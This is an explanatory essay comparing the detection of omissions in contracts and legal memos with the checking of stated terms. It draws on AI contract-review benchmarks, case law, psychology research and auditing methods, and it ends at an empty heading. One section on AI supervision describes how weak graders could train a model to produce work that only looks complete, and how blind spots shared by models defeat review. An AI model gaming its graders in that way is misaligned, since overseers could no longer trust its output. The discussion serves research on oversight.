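# Finding what a contract or legal memo leaves out, compared with checking what it says

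## The two jobs of a reviewer, and the kinds of omission

Contract review means reading an agreement for someone it binds, or soon will, to decide whether the terms are acceptable and what to change. A company that receives a supplier's draft has its own lawyer read it before signing. A company buying another business has a team read the contracts that business has signed, often hundreds, because the buyer may inherit the obligations. Lawyers call this due diligence. Junior lawyers at law firms do much of the reading, along with in-house lawyers, contract managers and outsourcing companies. Since 2023 they have used software built on large language models for some of it. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, a February 2025 comparison by Vals AI of such tools with practising lawyers, put the number of products at more than 80.

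An advice memo goes through a similar process. A client asks a legal question, a junior lawyer researches it and drafts an answer, and the senior lawyer responsible for the advice reads the draft before it goes to the client.

A reviewer has two jobs. The first is the stated-content check, which tests whether something on the page is correct, consistent with the rest of the document and acceptable to the client. The second is to notice omissions, which are things the document should contain, given its purpose and the facts, but does not. A document can pass the stated-content check and still have omissions. When Vals AI asked lawyers whether a particular contract allowed termination for cause or breach, they correctly answered that it did, but left out that in some circumstances the party in breach first had time to fix the breach. A stated-content check would have found no error in their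 answer, but a client who relied on it might have terminated too soon.

Reviewing a document for omissions may take as much skill as writing it, although many checks of what it says probably take less. A reader can see that a term is missing only if they have some idea of what the document should contain, and that seems to be much the same knowledge the drafter needed. If the expertise is the same, reviewing is not reliably easier than drafting, and someone who could not have written the document is poorly placed to vouch for it.

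### A sample agreement

Suppose a software company, Northgate, plans to host the booking and patient-records system of Alder, a chain of ten American clinics, for $120,000 a year. The two have agreed on a term sheet, a one-page summary of the main commercial points, which caps Northgate's liability at two years' fees, or $240,000. Northgate's lawyers then send a six-page draft contract in which clause 9 caps liability at three months' fees, or $30,000. Alder's lawyer can find this error by comparing the two documents, and nobody can seriously dispute it once she points it out.

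Checking what a document says is not always easier than finding what it leaves out. Howorth, a commentator quoted in the Law Gazette, worries about the drafted clause that is real and plausible but "simply wrong" for the matter in hand. To catch that kind of error, a reviewer has to understand the deal as well as the text.

The Northgate draft also lacks several things that Alder needs, and the gaps differ in what a reviewer must know to see them.

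1. The text itself points to the gap. Clause 4 obliges Northgate to meet the service levels in Schedule 2, and the draft stops at Schedule 1. The phrase "Confidential Information" has capital letters throughout and no definition. A patient reader with no legal training could find both.
2. A known list or a statute requires the term. American health privacy rules oblige a clinic to hold any outside company that handles patient records for it to certain written terms. The draft has none of them, and nothing in its six pages hints at the lack. The reviewer must know the rule, or have a checklist that includes it, such as a playbook, an organisation's written list of the positions it wants in a type of contract.
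3. The client's facts or instructions require the term. Alder's operations manager has mentioned in an email that the licence for the clinics' present system expires on 30 June. The draft sets no date by which the new system must work. A general checklist might prompt the reviewer to ask for a date, but only someone who has read the email knows that a date in July would be useless.
4. The gap concerns a contingency that nobody has listed. Northgate's fee rises each year in line with a published price index, and the draft makes no provision for the publisher dropping the index. Any example of this kind is slightly a cheat, since writing it down puts it on a list.

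The required list is the full set of points that a document ought to cover, whether or not anyone has written them down. A checklist is a written, partial version of that list. Deciding how many unlikely events the required list should include takes judgment, because a contract that provided for everything would never be finished.

The same division applies to a memo. The writer may promise a discussion of tax in the introduction and never provide it, forget a filing deadline that any practitioner in the field would have on a list, or ignore a fact in the client's letter that changes the answer. Memos add another difficulty because the missing item may be a court decision. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told the Law Gazette that AI models may lack access to some of the relevant case law, and that a lawyer cannot identify what is missing without checking the original citation.

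### Omissions and overlooked clauses

An overlooked clause is a term that is in the document but that the reviewer fails to notice. People say the reviewer "missed" both overlooked clauses and omissions, although the two are very different. A dispute in early 2025 illustrates the difference.

Vals AI gave a long services agreement to four AI tools and a group of lawyers and asked for any text relating to most-favoured-nation clauses, which promise a customer treatment at least as good as any other customer gets. One sentence required GlobalLogic, the supplier, to give the client access to its staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer", though the agreement did not use the term "most-favoured-nation". The lawyers and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel found the sentence. Harvey Assistant returned an irrelevant passage, and vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver found nothing.

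Noah Waisberg, in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, called this troubling. He had practised mergers and acquisitions law, where a promise of this kind can bind the company that buys the supplier, and he thought the wording fairly standard. Someone had suggested that awkward formatting was to blame, so he stripped the agreement to plain text and pasted it into GPT-4o, then a leading general model. It found no such clause. Later the same day, the same prompts produced an answer that quoted the sentence but treated the overlooked clause as an omission, arguably wrongly. The answer still stated that the agreement had no explicit most-favoured-nation clause, and it offered to draft one.

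The episode is thin evidence about AI tools. It rests on one question about one document, as Waisberg conceded, and he runs Zuva, whose competing product found the clause each time he tried it. Vecflow had already said, in Artificial Lawyer's *vLex + Vecflow Comment on Vals AI Study Results* (2025), that the study was six months old and that Oliver had since improved. By November 2025, *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) was reporting that specialised models could compete with lawyers at reviewing contracts, based on Harvey's own benchmark of more than 4,000 data points. Harvey was evaluating its own product, but general models have also improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 result is not a reliable measure of current tools.

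The dispute does show how differently the two failures are settled. Every reader knew from the question what to look for, and the answer was on the page, so anyone could end the argument by pointing to a sentence. A reviewer who reports an omission has no sentence to point to, and has to be sure that the term appears nowhere, under any name, in a document that may be as long as the 79-page GlobalLogic agreement. The reviewer then has to persuade others that the term belonged there.

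In one respect, Harvey's benchmark did involve information that was actually missing. Some of its contracts were side letters, short supplements that take terms from a main agreement, which the readers did not have. De la Roche found that the models sometimes made reasonable guesses about what the main agreement said, while the lawyers noted that the information was missing.

### When an absence is not a mistake

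Some absences do no harm because the law fills them. A default rule is the term the law supplies when a contract has none on the point. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in the United States, a buyer whose contract has no payment terms owes the full price when and where the goods arrive. *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, by Schwartz and Scott, describes a small set of default rules that common-law courts developed over centuries and can apply with hardly any knowledge of the trade. To apply the market damages rule, for example, a court needs to know only the difference between the contract price and the market price. Courts also supply terms for events that the parties never considered. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites an American case in which the price list that a contract relied on was no longer published,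 and an English case in which a music hall burned down and the judges treated its continued existence as an unstated condition of the contract.

Parties leave other gaps on purpose. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, discusses parties who cannot settle a point and leave it open to save the rest of the deal. Lawyers disagree about what a court should then do. In Ben-Shahar's example, a landlord and tenant agree on everything except the rent, and comparable properties rent for between $3,000 and $5,000 a month. A court that copies the market would set the rent at about $4,000, while one that wants to punish careless drafting would set it at $3,000 if the landlord wrote the lease. For deliberate gaps, Ben-Shahar instead proposes that whoever sues to enforce the deal must accept the terms most favorable to the other side, so a tenant who sues pays $5,000 and a landlord who sues receives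 $3,000.

A reviewer who finds a gap therefore has to ask what term the law would supply, whether that term suits the client, and whether the parties meant to leave the gap. Filling it carelessly can make things worse. Ben-Shahar notes that courts readily supply payment terms when a contract has none, but may refuse to enforce a contract in which the parties wrote that they would agree on those terms later. If Alder and Northgate have decided to postpone setting the price for an eleventh clinic, their contract will look the same as if they had both forgotten about it.

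### Perini v. Greate Bay

A construction dispute in New Jersey shows how much an omission from a contract can cost. In July 1983 the Sands casino in Atlantic City hired the Perini Corporation to manage a renovation for a fee of $600,000 plus expenses. The guaranteed maximum price was at first $16.8 million and later $24 million. Parts of the work ran past the summer season of 1984, and a panel of arbitrators voted two to one to award the casino more than $14.5 million in lost profits. The Supreme Court of New Jersey let the award stand in *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc.* (1992), which gives these figures. *The Timeless Lessons of Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a history of the case by the law firm McElroy, Deutsch, Mulvaney & Carpenter, points out that the award was more than 24 times the fee. An appeals court had thought it fairer to compare the award with the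 final project price, of which it was about 60%.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, attributes one loss to "the simple omission" of a waiver of consequential damages from a contract. In such a waiver, the parties give up claims for knock-on losses such as lost profits or lost rent. *Consequential Damages In Today's Construction Industry*, from the trade publication Construction Equipment, also reports that the contract had no such waiver.

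The opinion supports a more complicated account. Perini itself relied on the missing provision, arguing that if either side had contemplated lost profits, they would have written a provision about them. The argument failed because, under a default rule from the English case of Hadley v. Baxendale (1854), a party in breach owes the losses it had reason to foresee when it made the contract. The casino had told Perini repeatedly that it wanted the work done before the summer. The court did think Perini might have protected itself, but the protections it named were a clause barring damages for delay and a clause fixing damages in advance. The judges also did not decide for themselves that $14.5 million was the right sum, because they would overturn arbitrators only for a gross mistake of law. In 1994 they narrowed the grounds further, to fraud, corruption and similar wrongdoing, according to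 a later opinion from the New Jersey Courts.

Perini's contract lacked a completion date and a mutual waiver, and the missing date was easier to notice. The contract called for the parties to set the date when they set the maximum price, but they set only the price. Anyone who read that clause alongside the final papers could have noticed the omission. A contractors' association told the court that the contract was substantially the same as its own standard form, which followed those of the American Institute of Architects. McElroy, Deutsch, Mulvaney & Carpenter report that the Institute first added a mutual waiver to its general conditions in 1997, in response to this case. A reviewer who compared the draft with the standard form in 1983 would therefore probably have found no waiver in either, while the same comparison after 1997 would quickly have shown that the waiver was missing.

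From the casino's point of view, nothing was missing. Alder is in the same position because it will lose bookings if Northgate's system fails, so a reviewer who added a standard waiver to the draft would give away part of the client's claim.

### Measuring a review

A reviewer's performance can be measured by precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems, and recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer flagged. If the Northgate draft has eight real problems and Alder's lawyer flags ten items, six of them real, her precision is 6/10, or 60%, and her recall is 6/8, or 75%. Someone can calculate her precision by checking only the ten items she flagged, but to calculate her recall they must also have found the two problems she missed.

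People who train and supervise AI systems frame the underlying question as whether verification, judging a finished piece of work, is easier than generation, producing it. They care because they rely heavily on grading. A person or a second model scores an answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Graders also decide which systems are fit to use. There are soon more answers to grade than experts have time for. Vals AI estimated that marking its study by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours, and instead had a model check each answer against points that law firms had supplied. If verification is easier than generation, a grader can usefully supervise work that it could not have produced. But if noticing an omission requires the drafter's knowledge, a grader who lacks it will give full marks to an incomplete contract, and training on those marks will teach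 a model to write contracts that only look complete.

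## The case that finding an omission takes the skill of drafting

A reviewer who knows little about liability caps can look them up or ask a colleague when she finds one in a draft, because she knows from the clause what to ask about.

Alder's lawyer gets no such help with a missing term. She has to make her own list of what the contract ought to contain and cross off what she finds in Northgate's draft, and whatever remains is missing. Northgate's lawyers had to do the same thinking before they began writing, and their finished draft saves her little of it.

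### The argument in sets

Let R be the required list, D the set of terms that the draft contains, and R′ the reviewer's own list, meaning the terms she would expect to find. The omissions are R minus D, written R \ D. She can catch an omission only if it is also on her own list, so what she catches is

(R \ D) ∩ R′

where the symbol ∩ means "in both". Her list may also hold items that do not belong in R. If the draft lacks one of those, she raises a false alarm, as a reviewer for the Sands casino would have done by asking for a mutual waiver.

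Suppose a contract requires 20 terms and the draft omits four of them. The reviewer's list has 15 of the 20. If the terms missing from her list are unrelated to the ones the drafter omitted, each omitted term has a 15 in 20 chance of being on her list, and on average she catches three of the four. The chance that she catches all four is 1,365 in 4,845, or about 28%. So a reviewer who knows three-quarters of what the contract requires will miss at least one of the four omissions about 72% of the time.

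Now suppose she trained at the same firm as the drafter and learned from the same standard form. The form lacks some terms, so the drafter left them out and she does not expect them. If three of the four gaps fall among her five blind spots, she catches one, and if all four do, she catches none.

| | Unrelated blind spots (average) | Three of the four gaps among her blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Required terms on her list | 15 | 15 |
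| Of those, terms she finds in the draft | 12 | 14 |
| Omissions she catches | 3 | 1 |
| Omissions left in the contract | 1 | 3 |
| Stated terms she can check | 16 | 16 |

She knows the same amount in both cases. But when she shares the drafter's blind spots, she finds 14 of her 15 expected terms in the draft instead of 12, so the draft looks better to her. Her report will also be shorter, which the client will probably take as a good sign.

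She can check the 16 stated terms either way, because she sees each one as she reads. Some may be hard to check, but she will not skip one merely because she would never have thought of it herself.

Shared blind spots are probably common in practice. For example, Perini's contract and the standard form both seem to have lacked the same waiver. A language model that reviews a draft by a similar model may share many blind spots with it, and researchers have begun to measure how much models' errors overlap.

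The model is crude because it counts a missing payment date and a missing signature block as equal, and it treats R as settled when lawyers often disagree about what belongs in it. It also treats R′ as fixed before the reviewer opens the draft, but reading the draft can change R′. A reference to a missing Schedule 2 will add an item to almost anyone's list, and some of the psychology below suggests that reading a draft can also narrow a reader's idea of what matters.

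### Knowledge, generation and labour

The claim that finding omissions takes the skill of drafting could mean that the reviewer needs the same knowledge as the drafter, that she has to work out for herself what the document should contain, as the drafter did, or that she has to do as much work. The argument supports some of these readings much more strongly than others.

The case is strongest for knowledge, with two qualifications. First, the reviewer needs to know which terms belong in the contract, but not how to word them. Many people know that a hosting contract should cover data breaches but could not write the clause. Second, to catch every gap in one particular draft, she needs to know only the items in R \ D. A privacy specialist who could not have drafted the rest of Northgate's contract would spot the missing health-privacy terms at once, and if those were the only gap, she would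 miss nothing. She needs to know all of R only when she cannot predict what the drafter has left out and has to vouch for the whole document. That is the usual position of a lawyer who signs off on a contract, and of anyone who grades work from a system whose weaknesses are unknown. Someone who knows less than the drafter can therefore be a very useful reviewer, but cannot certify that nothing is missing.

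On generation, the argument shows that the reviewer's expectation of what should be there has to come from somewhere, but not that she has to produce it herself on the spot. Another lawyer may have written the list years ago, which is the basis of the reply from lists. A reviewer can also occasionally detect a gap without being able to name what would fill it. Someone who knows there are 50 American states and counts 49 on a list can tell that one is missing without knowing which. Contracts rarely come with a count, and probably the closest equivalent is a table of contents that refers to three schedules.

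The claim about labour does not follow, and for most contracts it is probably false. A list of twenty headings fits on a page, but turning it into wording that both sides will sign can take weeks. Memos may be different, because checking whether a memo has missed a court decision may require repeating most of the research, which is most of the work of producing a memo.

For the supervision of AI, it is the claim about knowledge that matters most, because a grader's speed adds nothing to its list.

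### Experts who see a gap at once

Experienced lawyers do not seem to find omissions by listing everything a draft should contain and crossing off what is there. A partner flips through a draft, stops, and asks where the indemnity is. If she simply recognises the gap, the argument appears to be wrong that a reviewer has to produce a list.

*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) gives a reason to think that it survives. Mazor, a psychologist, argues that people do not perceive absences directly. Someone who judges that there is no glass of water on the desk has failed to perceive one and believes that they would have perceived it if it were there. People often cannot report the expectations behind such a judgement, much as they can move an arm accurately without being able to say what they know about moving it.

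The more precisely readers know what to expect, the faster and more confidently they can judge that something is missing. A reader who sees I next to K in an alphabet notices at once that J is missing. A reader with only a vague idea of where the missing thing would have been makes the same inference slowly and tentatively. In an abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2016), Anne Hsu and colleagues use Bayesian inference to derive a related prediction, that the less probable an absence is, the more it should stand out.

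The partner can therefore be quick because she has read hundreds of such contracts and knows where the indemnity goes. Her speed is a sign that R′ is well organised in her head. She doesn't need to recite or write out anything, which rules out a literal reading of the claim about generation, but she still needs the knowledge. Quick recognition is likely to fail when a gap doesn't interrupt a familiar pattern the way a missing J does. For example, the date by which Alder's new system must work depends on an email, and the risk that a publisher drops the price index has no customary place in a contract.

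Mazor also argues that to conclude that something is absent, a person must trust that they would have noticed it. In his example, a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. A reviewer can run a similar check by searching a contract for a term that she knows is there. In experiments where people look for a faint image, they tend to be slower and less confident when they report that nothing is there, even when they are right. Some of that hesitation is justified when someone reviews a long agreement, because a term is easy to miss.

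### How people treat absent information

Knowing what should be there may not be enough, because people also tend to give absences too little weight. One form of this is the feature-positive effect, which Newman, Wolff and Hearst studied in experiments in 1980. When people learn to tell apart two things that differ only in whether they have some feature, they learn faster and make fewer mistakes if the correct choice is the one that has it. According to *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013), Newman, Wolff and Hearst suggested that a presence usually carries more information because most things are absent most of the time, and that people keep attending to presences even where the habit no longer helps.

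In a classroom exercise described in Tufts University's *CONCEPTS*, students see two groups of digits on each trial, such as 147 and 239, choose one, and learn immediately whether they were right. When the correct group is always the one containing a 4, the vast majority work out the rule within ten trials. When it is always the one without a 4, a student will almost certainly not work out the rule within twenty. The description gives no counts, but controlled experiments point the same way. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) gave adults cards of letters on which the distinguishing feature was a matching pair. Those for whom the pair marked the correct choice needed significantly fewer trials.

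In these tasks people have to discover that an absence matters. Cherubini and colleagues removed that difficulty. They gave 126 students 18 problems each about two decks of 100 cards, with a table showing how many cards in each deck carried each of several letters. The students then saw one card, were told which letters were on it and which were not, and had to decide which deck it probably came from. The letters present pointed to one deck and the letters absent pointed to the other, so a correct answer had to weigh both. The students relied too heavily on the letters present, even when the table gave the number of cards *without* each letter, and those who did so most tended to be more confident in their answers.

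In the set model's terms, the experimenters gave these students a complete R′ and even did the subtraction for them, but the students still gave the result too little weight. A lawyer who notices that a contract has no completion date and decides that the omission hardly matters may be making the same mistake.

Professionals may do better. Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier study that had directly tested for the effect in how people weigh hypotheses, and it involved physicians making real diagnoses. In that study, Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead (1981) reported that the physicians did not significantly underrate the importance of absent symptoms. The researchers were wary of this result because an absent symptom may often have coincided with a present one that pointed to the same diagnosis.

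Separate research on what marketing researchers call omission neglect is closer to document review. In the first of three experiments in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The experimenters then took the comments away and asked the students to list the features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, they named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about, so the description had partly determined the standard by which they would judge it.

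Knowledge reduced the effect. The researchers gave everyone an eight-question test on bicycles. The 91 students who scored lowest named, on average, 2.31 of the features they had seen and 1.00 of those they had not. The 18 who scored highest named 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eighteen people are too few to show that experts are immune, and some gap remained, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if experts work from their own list of features.

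In another of the experiments, 98 business students read praise of three features of a car and then divided 100% of importance among the car's features. Students whose form listed nine features and "all other attributes" gave the three praised features 34.7% between them. Other students got a form with only those three features and "all other attributes". To match the first group, they should have put about two-thirds of the weight on the last line, but they put 19.2% there. They also liked the car better, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, against 0.31 in the group with the full list. Since students gave too little weight to features covered only by a catch-all line, an "anything else?" question at the bottom of a review form is probably a weak safeguard against omissions.

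Students judging bicycles and cars are very different from lawyers judging contracts. Some of the effect may also have arisen because the students assumed, as people generally do of a speaker, that the experimenters had mentioned what was relevant. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues answer that this would not explain why the knowledgeable students behaved differently. In any case, Alder's lawyer has little reason to assume that Northgate has mentioned everything relevant to Alder.

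If the finding does carry over, the reviewer is worse off than the set model implies. As she reads, her list of what the contract should contain would shrink towards what the draft contains, so she would come to overlook some of the things the drafter overlooked, even if she had them all in mind at the start. That is a reason to write the list down before opening the contract, especially for reviewers who do not know the field well.

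### Wentworth, Wei and the general dispute

AI researchers argue about the same question in more general terms. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes the common view that checking is easier than producing. He suggests that this intuition comes from thinking about NP, a class of problems whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check. His counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

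A commenter under the post replied that this matters little in practice, because if he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't understand, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. That is a good answer for stated content, and Alder's lawyer should return any clause she does not understand. But she will send work back only if she has a doubt about it, and an omission outside R′ raises none. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth drew this distinction for software, saying that code a reviewer is unsure about is fairly safe because she will ask about it, and that the danger is code she feels sure of but has misjudged.

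The later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is closer to the problem of omissions than the halting example. Wentworth looks around his house at his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator, and guesses that most of them are worse than they need to be in ways he has never noticed. He does not know what to pay attention to, so the makers have little incentive to fix the flaws. He expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. Wentworth says that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks checking is generally easy enough for such delegation to work.

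Commenters objected that something can be hard to judge and still be easier to judge than to make. Hardly anyone who overlooks a refrigerator's faults could have built a better one. The objection is sound, and it applies to contracts. An operations manager at Alder who reads Northgate's draft will miss a great deal, but would do worse writing the contract from scratch. Still, the manager should not tell the board that the contract is complete, given how much a reader in that position will miss.

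A more hopeful reply is that people can get help finding omissions. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that when a language model flags a possible bug, deciding whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been. The same is true of many omissions. If a colleague or a model flags that the contract sets no date for the new system to start working, Alder's lawyer needs only a moment to agree. Suppose the helper's list also has 15 of the 20 required terms, and the terms it lacks are unrelated to the ones she and the drafter lack. The chance that both her list and the helper's lack a given term is then 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so together they catch 3.75 of the four gaps on average instead of three. If the two lists are identical, the helper adds nothing. The lawyer also has to reject suggestions that don't belong, which takes some knowledge of R. Another of Wentworth's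 commenters observed that fixing every problem a helper points out does not establish that none are left.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a reviewer has to catch everything. When a commenter cited reviewing academic papers as a case where checking is plainly easier, the reply was that it is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. The claim that a contract is complete covers every item in R, so one missing item makes it false. An adversary makes omissions even harder to catch. If Northgate's lawyers knew the five terms that Alder's lawyer never thinks of, they could leave out four of them and she would find nothing wrong.

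Jason Wei, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about checking, although he does not claim that it is always easier. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, his 2025 essay, describes a range of tasks. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, so checking what a document says can be the slow part of a review. Wei's examples do not contradict Wentworth, who needed only one counterexample to show that checking is not easier *in general*.

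Wei's more important point for contracts is that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and anyone with a good set of tests can find out whether a program works without reading it. He then proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. Training goes best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checking is quick and can cover many answers at once, the result of the check closely matches the answer's real quality, and answers can be ranked.

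The completeness of a contract meets several of these conditions poorly when reviewers judge it without a list. Lawyers disagree about what a contract should contain, an expert needs far more than a few seconds to decide, and a grader with blind spots will score some incomplete contracts as highly as complete ones. Writing R down in advance would help with all three problems. An expert would still have to write it, but only once, and many less knowledgeable reviewers could then use it on many drafts.

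How much this helps depends on how much of R anyone can write before seeing the deal. Wei's example is checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player". With a list of famous Dutch players, a checker could settle many answers quickly and would have to look up the rest. Similarly, a checker with a list of standard terms for contracts for hosting medical records would notice the missing privacy terms in Northgate's draft, but the list would not include Alder's 30 June deadline.

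## The case that a list, or a second draft, makes omissions easy to check

One can argue that review is easy even if the reviewer needs a list of what the contract should contain. An expert's list turns "what is missing?" into a series of questions such as "is there a clause on data breaches?", and a junior lawyer or a computer can answer each one by reading the draft. Ironclad, a company that sells contract software, advises customers to treat a playbook as "programming instructions for an AI system" rather than as guidance for a human expert.

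More recently, researchers who use language models as graders have argued that if nobody has written a list, a capable model can write its own version of the document and compare the two. Checking then requires one more draft, which is now inexpensive to produce.

### Playbooks, checklists, model forms and statutes

A playbook entry usually pairs a type of clause with an instruction. DocJuris' *Liability Limitations*, a published entry on liability caps, includes an instruction to add a cap if the contract has none. Many entries lack such an instruction. Ironclad recommends measurable commands, such as rejecting any clause that caps liability below $500,000. That command would apply to the $30,000 cap in Northgate's draft, but not to a contract with no cap. A reviewer can use a playbook to find omissions only where its author has written down what to do when a clause is absent. The playbook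 also has to be the right client's, since adding a cap to a contract without one would help Northgate and hurt Alder.

A practitioner's checklist is more general. LexisNexis' *Commercial Contract Drafting and Review Checklist* lists standard terms such as insurance, termination, audit rights and notices. As its title indicates, it is used for both drafting and reviewing, which fits the claim that the two jobs draw on the same knowledge. Other checklists write out full questions. Staff at the University of Illinois learn from *Contract Review Essential Questions, Considerations and Common Issues* to ask whether both parties can terminate for cause and for convenience and, if not, whether there is a reason. Anyone can answer the first question by reading the contract, but the second takes judgement.

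A model form is a complete sample contract. The reviewer goes through it clause by clause and checks whether the draft has an equivalent for each, as a reviewer of Perini's contract could have done with the architects' form.

Some statutes also specify what a contract must contain. Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies when one company hires another to handle personal data. Their contract must state how long the processing will last, its purpose, the types of data and the categories of people concerned. It must also require the hired company to act only on documented instructions, to return or delete the data at the end, and to allow audits, among other things. According to the text in ISW Legal's *Chapter 4 · Controller and Processor*, the regulation also lets the European Commission and national regulators issue standard clauses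 on these points, so the list can come with a model form. The American health privacy rules that apply to Alder would give a similar list.

In *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022), Amaral, Azeem and colleagues turned Article 28 and the provisions it refers to into 45 short requirements, 26 mandatory and 19 good practice. They wrote software that breaks most requirements into parts, such as who must do what and under which conditions, and looks for a sentence in the agreement with matching parts. Checking 30 real agreements against the 45 requirements produced 1,350 yes-or-no questions.

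The agreements failed 750 of them, or 25 each on average. Even if every agreement lacked all 19 good-practice points, the average agreement would still have failed six mandatory requirements. The software found 618 of the 750 failures and raised 76 false alarms, for a recall of 82% and a precision of 89%. It took about two and a half minutes to check an agreement of 200 sentences. The researchers estimated that a person who knew the relevant articles very well would need half an hour.

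Newer software probably does better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared language models with AutoCompliance, an older program that checks whether privacy policies contain what the GDPR requires. Every combination of model and prompt outperformed AutoCompliance.

A checker who is given the correct answer can judge other answers without having known it beforehand. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models judged answers to factual questions after being given the correct ones. A model that had first got a question wrong could still judge other answers to it accurately. So the person or program that applies a list can know much less than the person who wrote it.

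### Writing the list and knowing when it applies

The usual objection is that an expert had to write the list. Amaral and colleagues drew theirs from a statute but still needed three Linklaters lawyers, who spent 46 hours in sessions with them correcting and refining the requirements. The lawyers also strongly recommended two of the 26 mandatory items, the identity and contact details of each party, which the regulation does not explicitly require.

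That is a good argument that a list still requires expertise, but a weak argument about cost. Spread over a thousand agreements, the sessions took about eight minutes of lawyers' time per agreement, assuming all three attended throughout.

The expert does have to update the list when the law changes. *A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs* (2023) lists such changes among the main drawbacks of rule-based checking. The problem is larger in American government contracts, for which regulations prescribe long lists of clauses. According to Gill (2026), in *How to Improve Contract Clause Logic Software Automation*, contracting officers often copy pages of clauses from an old contract and so miss those that the law has since added. Gill works for the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, where he started a project in 2017 to build software that reads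 a draft contract and recommends the correct clauses. It has since identified more than 200,000 clause errors, though that total includes outdated and inapplicable clauses as well as missing ones.

Gill's software also shows how much the choice of clauses can depend on the facts of a deal. In a simple case, from the University of Illinois, one clause goes into every contract, and another, about defaulted student loans, applies only if the contractor is an individual. In federal contracting, more than 100 facts can trigger a clause, and a single overlooked fact, such as that the contractor is a university, can change which version of a clause is correct.

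The tax agency's software infers 114 such facts from keywords in the draft, and users can overrule it. They overruled it 19% of the time on whether the contract had a firm fixed price, 11% of the time on whether it was for a commercial item, and less than 5% of the time on most of the other facts. Gill thinks these percentages understate the errors because they include only the ones users corrected.

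Checking an entry on a list can therefore mean deciding whether the term applies to this deal as well as whether the draft has it. Careful reading is enough to tell whether the draft has the term, but deciding whether it applies may take someone who understands both the deal and the rule. Clearer questions can help. Gill describes a Naval Postgraduate School study of the Defense Department's clause software, in which officers answer questions about their contract and get a list of the clauses it needs. Many of the questions were hard to interpret, and users answered more accurately after the researchers used AI to rewrite them in plain language with examples.

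Rewording a checklist doesn't help with a case its author never imagined. A checklist can include a question about what happens if a price index disappears only after somebody has thought of that problem, often because it has already hurt someone else. The architects' form gained its mutual waiver this way, years after Perini needed one.

Lists therefore work best for terms that a statute or common practice requires. They cannot supply facts specific to one client, such as Alder's 30 June deadline.

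### How auditors look for missing entries

Auditors have a method for finding missing information. Suppose a company's accounts record a $5,000 debt to a supplier. To test whether the debt exists, the auditor starts from the entry and looks for the invoice behind it. To test whether the accounts are complete, the auditor has to start from the invoices and look for matching entries, because an unrecorded debt has no entry to start from.

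Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of an international auditing standard, testing the recorded debts is not relevant when an auditor suspects that they are understated. Useful evidence includes unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and payments made after the period. Under the American standard, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a test's relevance also depends on whether it is designed to detect understatement or overstatement.

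Some auditors still test in the wrong direction. In a December 2023 description of common failings, ACCA, an accountancy body that monitors its members' audits, said some auditors had tested whether a company had recorded all its sales by checking that the invoice numbers ran in sequence. ACCA called this "effectively confirming that the accounting system can count". The auditors should have started from sales orders or till rolls.

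For a contract, the equivalent of the invoices is any record of the deal outside the draft, such as the term sheet, the emails and the client's instructions. Alder's lawyer can go through each line of the term sheet and each email and check whether the draft covers it. When she reaches the operations manager's email about the licence that expires on 30 June, she looks for a date by which the new system must work and finds none. She has to see that the email matters, but she needs no special knowledge of hosting contracts. If she works in the other direction, from clause 9 to the term sheet, she finds that the liability cap is wrong. Both checks are worth doing, but only the one that starts outside the draft can reveal an omission.

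The same is true when she uses a playbook. If she reads through the draft and looks up each clause in the playbook, she can finish without reaching the entry for a clause that Northgate left out. She has to go through the playbook instead and look up each entry in the draft.

The auditor's method works less well for contracts than for accounts. A purchase nearly always leaves an invoice somewhere, but the manager might have mentioned 30 June only on the telephone, and nobody at Alder has written an email about the price index. The source also has to be independent of the draft. If Northgate's lawyers prepared the term sheet as well, it may have the same gaps. IAASA adds that even an independent source may be unreliable if it is not knowledgeable, and a busy operations manager could easily lack the knowledge needed. Auditors also have trouble with checklists. Another failing on ACCA's list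 was relying so heavily on the firm's audit manual that the auditor stopped thinking about the particular client.

### What Spellbook's audit counted

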